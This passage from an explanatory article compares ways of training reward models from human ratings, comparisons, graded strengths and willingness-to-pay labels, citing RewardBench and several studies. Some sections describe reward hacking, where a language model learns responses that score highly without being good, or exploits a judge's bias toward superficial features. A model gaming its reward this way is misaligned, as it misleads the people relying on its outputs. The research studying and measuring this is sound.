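| Slightly better (m = 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Slightly better (m = 1) | 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Much better (m = 3) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Much better (m = 3) | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The margin loss keeps pushing the scores apart even when the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide gap. The weighted loss has the most effect on strong preferences that the model has not yet learned, and little effect on them once it has.

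The test was RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the better response the higher score, and the overall result is the average over four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The regression model scored 93.0 when it learned only helpfulness, and 92.4 when it learned all five attributes. The comparison models did as follows:

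| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that regression and comparison work about equally well if the loss uses all the information in the labels. Plain Bradley-Terry did worst, and it was the only method that discarded the preference strengths annotators had recorded. The margin loss used the strengths but gained nothing from them unless training started from the regression model. Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the best result, although only the weighted loss improved on the regression model it started from. The researchers raised that model's score to 94.1 by moving its weights in the same direction as the second stage of training had, but about one and a half times as far.

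Most of these differences are small. If all the prompts counted equally, a score of 93 would have a standard error of about half a point from the chance selection of prompts alone. Wang and colleagues also reported only the saved version of each model that scored highest on RewardBench, which makes all the results a little optimistic. The gap of 0.3 between regression and weighted comparison is therefore too small to interpret, but the gap of 1.5 between regression and plain Bradley-Terry is more likely to be real.

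The amounts of data also differed, even though both kinds of label came from the same collection. The regression model made two passes over nearly 20,000 rated responses. The comparison models had 6,766 pairs, because filtering out ties and disputes had left cleaner but fewer comparisons. They made only one pass, since further passes led to overfitting.

In early experiments, Wang and colleagues turned differences between ratings into preference labels, but found these labels disappointing for training Bradley-Terry models. This fits the results from Mechanical Turk, where comparisons derived from scores contained more errors than comparisons people made directly.

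### A scale from 0 to 4

Regression was probably competitive because the rating form had already removed most of the scale problem. Raters gave every response a number from 0 to 4, whatever the prompt. If the model's predictions stay in that range, the derivative of half the squared error is never larger than 4. That is close to the limits of 1 for plain comparisons and 3 for weighted ones, and far below the 1,600 points for a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man. No single response can dominate training, and the targets don't grow while the model learns.

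The totals in the 2017 robotics experiment had none of these advantages, so the two results are compatible. The HelpSteer2 ratings were also averages over several people who followed detailed instructions, so one generous or strict annotator affected them less than Anna or Ben would have alone.

A fixed rating scale cannot show differences between responses that all get the highest rating. HelpSteer2 responses already averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so that rating could separate few of them. As language models improve, more responses will get the highest rating, and annotators will need either a comparison or a new scale to record which is better.

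Regression also made the model's scores meaningful on their own. They usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful response. The best comparison model's scores ranged from -33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench and are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### What a RewardBench score is worth now

All these scores date from October 2024, when the model that scored 94.1 led a public ranking of more than 140 models, so the score does not show that it leads today. The score also partly measured agreement with GPT-4, which supplied the "correct" answers in some parts of the hard-chat category. Wang and colleagues' model was within 2.2 points of its closest rival on the parts with human answers, but 11 to 19 points behind on the parts with GPT-4's answers. Wang and colleagues suspected that the rival had trained on GPT-4's judgements.

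Ranking fixed pairs is also only a partial test of a reward model. A language model trained against the reward model may learn to produce responses that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. A reward model that does well on RewardBench can still be easy to exploit in this way.

A more recent paper, *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tests for this directly. It used RewardBench and a second benchmark, RM-Bench, and also checked what happened when a language model optimised its responses against each reward model. The same models scored much lower on RM-Bench. One scored 79.9 on RewardBench and 64.4 on RM-Bench.

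### Training on both kinds of label at once

Wang and colleagues used ratings and comparisons one after the other, while Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained on both together. Their network has shared layers and two outputs. One output is a single score, trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other rates several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and is trained on ratings with squared error. The total loss is the sum of these two losses. The comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts and responses, so people don't have to label the same data both ways.

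The method relies on a connection between the two losses. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so if the predicted difference between two scores is off by 0.4, the predicted probability of a preference is off by at most 0.1. Accurate scores therefore guarantee accurate preferences, but the converse doesn't hold, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the preferences.

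With 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's 20,000 ratings, joint training improved both outputs on RewardBench:

| Model and output | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2 billion parameters), comparison score | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma (2 billion parameters), attribute ratings | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters), attribute ratings | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The joint models were also trained on more labels in total. A model trained only on ratings did not use the 40,000 comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from combining two kinds of label. The source of the improvement may not matter to anyone who already has both datasets. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a 7-billion-parameter model trained their way beat an older 70-billion-parameter model, though by only 89.0 to 88.8.

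The tests for reward hacking give a better reason to combine the labels. The researchers trained a small language model against each reward model and scored its responses with a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges. When the reward model was trained only on comparisons, its own score kept rising, but the gold score rose slowly and then fell. With joint training, both scores rose throughout. Zhang and colleagues think that rating several attributes makes it harder for a poor response to score well, because it has to look good on all of them.

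Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models was less reliable. It resisted reward hacking during reinforcement learning, but it was worse than the comparison model alone at picking the best of many responses, because the weak rating model made the average less accurate.

The size of the benefit depended on the model and the prompts. With Mistral and prompts from a different source than the training data, neither the comparison-only model nor the jointly trained one showed clear reward hacking, though joint training still gave higher gold scores. The gold model was a network trained on preference data, so these results don't show that people would have preferred the higher-scoring responses.

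### When the judge is a language model

Language models now often replace human annotators, both for labeling training data and for evaluating other models. They can score one response at a time or compare two, but the reasons for preferring comparisons from people may not apply to them. For example, a model that scores each response in a separate conversation can't become stricter as it works through them.

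According to *SCAN* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, earlier studies usually found comparisons more reliable than separate scores when language models were the judges, too. But its method avoids comparisons because they require many more judgements. For each prompt, comparing every pair takes 45 judgements for 10 models and 4,950 for 100, whereas scoring each model separately takes 10 and 100.

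Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that superficial features swayed comparisons more often than separate scores. They gave some responses features that the judge tended to favour, without making those responses better. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35 per cent of comparisons, but in only 9 per cent of cases when the judge scored each response separately. This is probably because a small bias can decide a comparison between responses of similar quality, but may be too small to move a score by a whole point. A language model in training could exploit this weakness of comparisons by learning to produce the favoured features.

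Comparisons also depend on the order of the responses. In HelpSteer2, people chose the second response 5 percentage points more often than the first. The second responses also tended to get higher ratings, so they may have been slightly better. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of GPT-4 and Claude as judges, in which position bias was between 25 and 75 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also trained Llama to read both responses together and pick the better one. The best version scored 90.0 on RewardBench, below every model that scored responses separately, including those trained on comparisons. Versions that explained their choice scored even lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that the task is harder because the model in effect has to score both responses before it can choose. If they are right, these models lose the main advantage of comparing, since people seem to compare responses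 without scoring each one first.

Forcing a model judge to choose can also produce preferences between responses that it scores almost equally. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on the same pairs of responses. When the judges scored the responses separately, the average gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, and neither judge gave one set of responses significantly higher scores overall. When the judges had to pick a winner, their choice changed on many questions with almost equal scores when the researchers repeated the comparison.

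Two responses with equal ratings may therefore still differ in quality, as sometimes seems to have happened with the HelpSteer2 annotators, or they may be equally good. A single forced choice produces a winner in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Repeating the comparison with the responses in both orders can, but it requires more judgements. Wang and colleagues did the equivalent with people by asking at least three annotators about most pairs and discarding pairs without a clear winner.

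## What do comparisons fail to tell a reward model, and can it be put back?

An error-free judge comparing two clips of equal length would give the same label if every true reward were multiplied by 1,000 or raised by 5. This protects the reward model from differences in scale, but it also means that comparisons can't show where the reward's zero lies or how large its unit is. How much this matters depends on how a designer uses the learned scores.

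### At most one bit per answer

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It carries less when the answer is predictable. If clip A is already known to have an 88 per cent chance of being chosen, the choice adds about 0.53 bits on average.

Allowing ties raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, but only if ties are as common as each of the other two answers. If 5 per cent of pairs tie, the limit is 1.24 bits. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties gave their reward model significant information as long as they were not too common.

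The 700 comparisons in each of their robotics tasks therefore carried at most about 1,100 bits. If no clip appeared twice, these labels covered 1,400 clips, whose order takes about 12,600 bits to specify. The labels could not even have ranked all the clips, so the reward model had to generalise from features that the clips shared.

Data for language models are just as sparse. Sun and colleagues point out that N responses usually come with only N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N·log(N). They proved that a network that scores responses by their features can still recover the true rewards up to an added constant, given enough comparisons and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model. More comparisons of the same kind can't determine that constant.

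### The missing zero

Suppose that an agent has to reach the exit of a maze. The exit is 10 steps away, the episode ends when the agent gets there, and otherwise it ends after 100 steps. The true reward is -1 per step. Adding a constant to that reward changes the best policy:

| Reward per step | Return for going straight to the exit | Return for wandering for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | -10 | -100 |
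| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

The agent should hurry to the exit if the reward per step is -1, but avoid it for as long as possible if the reward is 1. In every row, any two five-step clips from inside the maze have equal totals, so a judge who makes no errors would always call them a tie. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and report that the problem arose "dramatically" in their experiments.

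The reward's unknown zero point doesn't affect which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. If every episode has 100 steps, for example, adding 2 to the reward at each step adds 200 to every policy's return.

Christiano and colleagues made all their episodes the same length in this sense, but gave a different reason. They wanted the agent to learn only from the judge's preferences, and an episode that ends when a robot falls over also gives the agent information about the task. Knox and colleagues suggest that the missing zero may partly explain why researchers so often fix episode length when they learn from comparisons.

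The 2017 system would have had trouble without this choice. It normalised the predicted rewards to a mean of 0, because the labels did not determine their average level. A robot whose movements scored below average would have received a negative reward at nearly every step. If falling had ended the episode, its best policy might have been to fall at once to avoid further negative rewards.

Language models usually give one response to each prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change which one is best. But a designer needs a fixed zero point to compare scores with a fixed threshold, for example to withhold any answer that scores below 2. Comparisons between two answers to the same question fit scores of 3 and 2 exactly as well as scores of -3 and -4, but the threshold would allow both answers in the first case and block both in the second.

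Comparing clips of unequal length can restore the reward's zero point. Knox and colleagues tested this in a delivery game, where people compared three-step clips of a van on a grid. In the first round, both clips in a pair always had the same number of steps before the episode ended. Training a reward model on these labels, under the assumption that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, always produced policies that were worse than random.

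The second round included pairs in which one van reached the end a step or two before the other. Since no reward follows the end of an episode, a preference for the shorter clip shows that the extra steps have a negative reward. With enough data from both rounds, the same kind of reward model led to near-optimal policies. The second round also paired clips that reached the end with clips that did not, so unequal length may not fully explain this result. The labels were still comparisons, so this remedy does not bring back the scale problem.

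### The missing unit

Suppose one reward model learns from comparisons of a robot's cooking and another from comparisons of its cleaning. In both models, a score gap of 2 means that judges prefer the higher-scoring clip 88 per cent of the time. The gap does not show whether better cooking is worth more than better cleaning, so we cannot decide how the robot should spend an hour by adding the two scores.

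Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the same difficulty arises within a single language model. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100, while model B has better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although its improvements total only 0.4.

Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm can always pick the best available model from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Their proof uses two models, A and B, that differ on only two prompts. For example, A might be better on a medical prompt and B on an essay prompt. A developer who cares more about medicine wants A, and one who cares more about essays wants B. Both agree about which response to each prompt is better, so they provide identical labels. Any algorithm must therefore choose the same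 model for both, and that model will be the wrong one for one of them.

They also proved exactly which changes to the scores never affect which model is best: multiplying all scores by the same positive number and adding a constant that can differ between prompts. Using a different multiplier for each prompt can change which model is best. So for a language model that answers each prompt once, the scores need a common unit across prompts, which comparisons don't provide, but they don't need a zero.

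A common unit is necessary because training can't find the best response to each prompt independently. The model has limited capacity and has to stay close to the model it started as, so improving some responses makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs during a training run on comparisons. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 per cent of the pairs ended higher than it began.

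The theorem requires the algorithm to be right for every possible preference and every set of available models, so an algorithm that fails this test could still do well in most real cases. The theorem also assumes that labels have no random errors. When they do, the Bradley-Terry model can use those errors to estimate distances, if its assumptions hold.

### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that picking the best of several answers to one prompt requires only their order. They extend this to contextual bandits, problems in which a system sees a situation and chooses one action that doesn't affect later situations. The reward model then doesn't have to predict preference probabilities accurately, and they propose training an ordinary classifier instead.

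Their argument works if the system is free to take the top-ranked option in every situation. Once it has to weigh outcomes by their probability, distances matter too. Take a bad, a middling and a good outcome, and let the agent choose between the middling one for certain and an even gamble on the other two:

| Scores of the three outcomes | Certain middling outcome | Average of the gamble | Better choice |
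|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | Middling outcome |
| 0, 1 and 10 | 1 | 5 | Gamble |

Error-free comparisons between the outcomes are the same in both rows. An agent in a random environment faces such choices all the time. A designer also faces one when choosing between a model that gives middling answers to every prompt and one that gives good answers to half and bad answers to the rest.

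A comparison between single outcomes can't reveal the distance between them, but comparisons between clips that contain several events can reveal some distances, as in the example of the ghost and the pellets. Comparisons between gambles can also reveal distances. In the upper row, the gamble becomes the better choice once the chance of the good outcome exceeds two thirds, and in the lower row, once it exceeds one tenth. The probability at which a judge is indifferent between the gamble and the middling outcome therefore shows how far up the middling outcome lies between the two extremes.

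Knox and colleagues connect this idea to the utility theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. They also note that Skalse and colleagues assumed comparisons between distributions over behaviours in their 2022 work on what can be inferred about rewards. The label for a gamble is still just a choice, so it introduces no large targets into training. But the choice is harder for the judge, who has to think about probabilities instead of watching two clips.

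### Distance and disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the reward gap between two options from how much judges disagree about them, so the learned gap is the true gap divided by the spread of the judges' errors. Sun and colleagues treat that spread as the same for every pair. If some pairs are easier to judge than others, the learned gaps are not all in the same unit.

Consider two pairs of answers. One pair differs only by an obvious spelling mistake, and the other by a medical error that few people would recognise:

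| Difference between the answers | True gap | Spread of judges' errors | Learned gap | Judges who prefer the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Medical error | 100 | 100 | 1 | 73% |

The medical error is a hundred times as important as the spelling mistake, but its learned reward gap is only a fifth as large, so training would penalize the spelling mistake more.

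Whitfill and Slocum also point out that if nearly all judges prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and nearly all prefer safe medical advice to obviously dangerous advice, the two choice frequencies are almost the same. A difference between 99.9 and 99.9999 per cent could in principle separate the pairs, but it is too small to measure with an ordinary dataset. Most datasets have a single label for each pair, so a reward model has to infer the rate of disagreement from other, similar pairs.

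Sun and colleagues show that the score gap between two responses becomes harder to estimate precisely as judges agree more. A small error in the estimated probability P produces an error in the gap about 1/(P·(1 - P)) times as large. This factor is 4 when judges are evenly divided and 101 when 99 per cent of them agree. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality when the aim is to learn the size of the gap.

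They also recommend comparing answers to different prompts, because such answers tend to differ more in quality and judges are therefore more likely to rank them correctly. In one calculation, they assume that the quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution. About 67 per cent of labels are correct if its standard deviation equals the spread of the judges' errors, and 84 per cent if the variance is ten times as large.

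Comparisons across prompts would also give the scores for different prompts a common zero, so that one threshold could work for all of them. They would not fully solve the problem of trade-offs, because even a complete ranking of every answer to every prompt does not determine how far apart the scores are, just as ranking the three outcomes did not in the gamble.

### Do people add up rewards?

The reward models for clips discussed so far are all based on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues doubted this. In a maze with a reward of -1 per step, two steps towards the exit and two steps away from it both total -2, yet most people would surely prefer the clip that heads for the exit.

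They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, the amount of return that its decisions gave up. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) - (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the highest return available from a state. Suppose that both clips begin five steps from the exit, so V(start) is -5. Two steps towards the exit cost 2 and leave the agent in a state worth -3, so the regret is -5 - (-2 - 3), or 0. Two steps away also cost 2 but leave it in a state worth -7, so the regret is 4.

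To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people the delivery game on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and moves usually cost 1 or 2. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each account predicted held-out preferences, using cross-entropy:

| Account of how people choose | Loss on held-out preferences |
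|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
| Sum of rewards | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Sum of rewards, start value and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, although much of their behaviour remained unpredictable. The fitted weights lay between those of the two accounts, but closer to regret's. People gave the end value almost as much weight as the rewards, and the start value about half as much. Adding the 2017 assumption that some answers are random did not improve any of the predictions.

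Under the regret account, comparisons also contain information about the zero point of the reward scale, because adding a constant to every reward can change which decisions are best and therefore which clip has less regret. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons always identify a reward function with the right set of best policies.

Judging decisions instead of outcomes also helps with gambles. In one of their examples, a safe action brings 0, and a risky action is equally likely to bring a loss of 10 or a win. Someone who judges outcomes ranks the win above 0 and 0 above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Someone who judges decisions prefers the safe action if the win is worth 9 and the risky action if it is worth 11, even when the clip shows the risky action leading to a loss.

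When Knox and colleagues trained reward models on the human preferences, both accounts led to near-optimal policies if there were enough labels, but the regret account did so more often when there were few. The evidence comes from one predictable game in which people knew the exact reward for every event. People can't judge regret reliably if they don't know what the best behaviour looks like, and in harder tasks they may often not know.

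Learning from regret still uses comparison labels and a comparison loss, so it does not bring back the scale problem. But the learner needs to know the highest return available from each state under every candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues approximated these values with policies they had prepared for 70 other reward functions, which would be much harder in a large task.

### Asking how much better

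Many annotation forms now ask how much better one response is than another. Each answer on a form with seven options can carry up to 2.8 bits of information. Researchers still have to convert these grades into a training signal for the reward model.

One option is a soft label, which replaces the 1 for the preferred response with a smaller probability. Training then has a finite score gap to aim for. This table uses a set of probabilities that Afsharrad and colleagues give as an example:

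| Grade | Soft label | Score gap that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |

As with ordinary comparisons, no label can cause a huge correction. But the designer sets the distances, and choosing 0.95 and 0.65 makes a significant difference nearly five times as large as a negligible one.

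Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a judge choose any strength between 0 and 1. In place of a person, they used a program that set the strength from the true rewards. It found the 10th and 90th percentiles of all clip rewards, converted the better clip's reward to a position between them, and gave that clip a label of

0.5 + 0.5 · position

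The percentiles stop a few extreme clips from distorting the labels, but the program must now estimate the range of rewards. That range can move as the agent improves, so the same pair of clips can get a different label later. This brings back part of the scale problem, although it affects the labels rather than the size of the corrections.

The formula also measures how good the better clip is, not the gap between the two clips. If the percentiles are 0 and 100, a clip worth 95 gets a label of 0.975 against a clip worth 94, but a clip worth 10 gets only 0.55 against a clip worth -50. Cao and colleagues report higher rewards with these labels than with fixed preferences in simulated robotics tasks. That improvement may come from the added information about the better clip, so it isn't clear evidence that knowing the gap helps.

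Wang and colleagues tested margins and strength-weighted losses on human labels. These methods also rely on numbers the designer picks, and the corrections they make are limited too.

Afsharrad and colleagues wanted to learn the numbers from the data instead. They used ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories. The reward model's score difference d falls somewhere on a line that thresholds divide into sections, one for each grade. If ζ is the threshold at the top of a grade's section, the probability of that grade or a lower one is

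1 / (1 + e^(-(ζ - d)))

Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the chance of each grade. With thresholds at -3, -1.5, -0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a score difference of 2 in favour of response A leads to these predictions:

| Grade | Section of the line | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A is much better | Above 3 | 27% |
| A is better | 1.5 to 3 | 35% |
| A is slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 20% |
| About equal | -0.5 to 0.5 | 11% |
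| B is better to any degree | Below -0.5 | 8% |

Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together. If annotators use "much better" for small differences, the highest threshold moves down. In one test, even when the researchers shifted every label by one grade, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels.

Ordinal regression doesn't bring back large corrections. For a grade between thresholds a and b, the derivative of the loss with respect to d is 1 - σ(a - d) - σ(b - d), which always lies between -1 and +1. Here σ is the logistic function. Afsharrad and colleagues also penalised large thresholds to keep the scores and thresholds from growing without limit.

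They trained three language models on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks, which gave twelve comparisons between methods. Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in seven. A margin, a weighted loss or soft labels had the highest in four, and a different form of ordinal regression had the highest in one. Some of the differences were tiny, so ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds looks competitive at ranking responses but not clearly better than the other methods.

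It was better at predicting strength. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade for 30 per cent and came within one grade for 73 per cent. When the researchers trained reward models with the other losses and fitted thresholds afterwards, the best of them scored 16 and 49 per cent.

The researchers also found that, compared with plain Bradley-Terry, ordinal regression reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282, and the average score gap in those errors from 3.8 to 0.5. They take the smaller gap as a sign that the remaining errors are less severe, but it could also reflect a change of scale, because learned scores have no fixed unit and a penalty on the thresholds tends to shrink them. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would have reduced its average gap to 0.5 without correcting any errors.

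Learned thresholds also only partly solve the problem of the missing unit. They map "much better" to a score gap, but annotators may choose "much better" when the difference is a typing error on one prompt and a dangerous mistake on another.

### Asking what the difference is worth

For each pair of responses, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Economists use such willingness-to-pay questions to measure how strongly people want something. Five dollars is five times one dollar on every prompt, but the top grade on a five-point scale is not necessarily worth five times the lowest.

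Five annotators labelled more than 25,000 pairs. They reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which hypothetical and real payments were fairly similar. For some pairs, annotators used an improvement with a value of 1 as the reference instead of money.

The reward model learns from these amounts by regression. If w is the payment for moving from response y to response y′, the loss is

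(r̂(y′) - r̂(y) - w)²

Whitfill and Slocum proved that this always leads to the best available model, given enough labels to cover every prompt and response. The proof assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount and report their values accurately.

This remedy brings back the scale problem. For a new reward model that scores all responses equally, a payment of 100 produces a correction 500 times as large as a payment of 0.2. This is partly intended, because the medical error should count for more than the wording. But an annotator who types an extra zero by mistake would have far too much influence, and a rich annotator might outweigh a poor one.

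Whitfill and Slocum therefore rescaled the payments before training, so that their overall spread matched that of the score differences in Bradley-Terry models. They also suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which has the same limits as normalising each person's ratings. The remaining problem is milder than in the 2017 robotics tasks, because the payments had few extreme values and didn't grow during training, and a constant added to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

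Two of their checks on the payments provide weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. They found that the payments did not follow a logistic distribution and took this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But in Sun and colleagues' account, the logistic distribution describes how judges differ over the same pair, not how gaps vary from pair to pair. They also report that training on payments instead of comparisons reduced the error in predicting new payments by 56 per cent. Some of that reduction may come from a difference in units, since comparison labels don't tie the learned scores to money.

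The experiments on language models give better evidence. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began. The new version, CDPO, fits the differences between these scores to the payments.

In the most direct test, annotators stated which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three prompts. CDPO favoured a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83 per cent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO did so in 92 per cent and DPO in 33 per cent. The payments were therefore noisy but still contained useful information about trade-offs, at least for choices involving so few prompts.

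In a larger test, an existing reward model supplied either the exact score difference for each pair or only its sign. CDPO learned from the differences and reached a mean reward 50 per cent higher than DPO, which used only the signs. After 2,000 training steps, CDPO had already passed the reward DPO reached after 14,000. This is nearly the opposite of the 2017 result in robotics, where regression on error-free scores did much worse than learning from comparisons. The regression was probably easier here because its targets were differences between responses to the same prompt, on a scale chosen to suit the training.

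The benefit was smaller with human payments:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred response, differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO chose the preferred response about as often as DPO overall, but did better on pairs that mattered more and worse on matters of style. The payments should produce this trade-off. Claude, another language model, rated the importance of each pair, so its ratings are a more independent measure than the weighting by payment. But Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for these results, and the figures depended heavily on how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. CDPO chose the preferred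 response in 65 per cent of pairs and DPO in 50 per cent when this constraint was weaker, but both did so in only 34 per cent when it was stronger.
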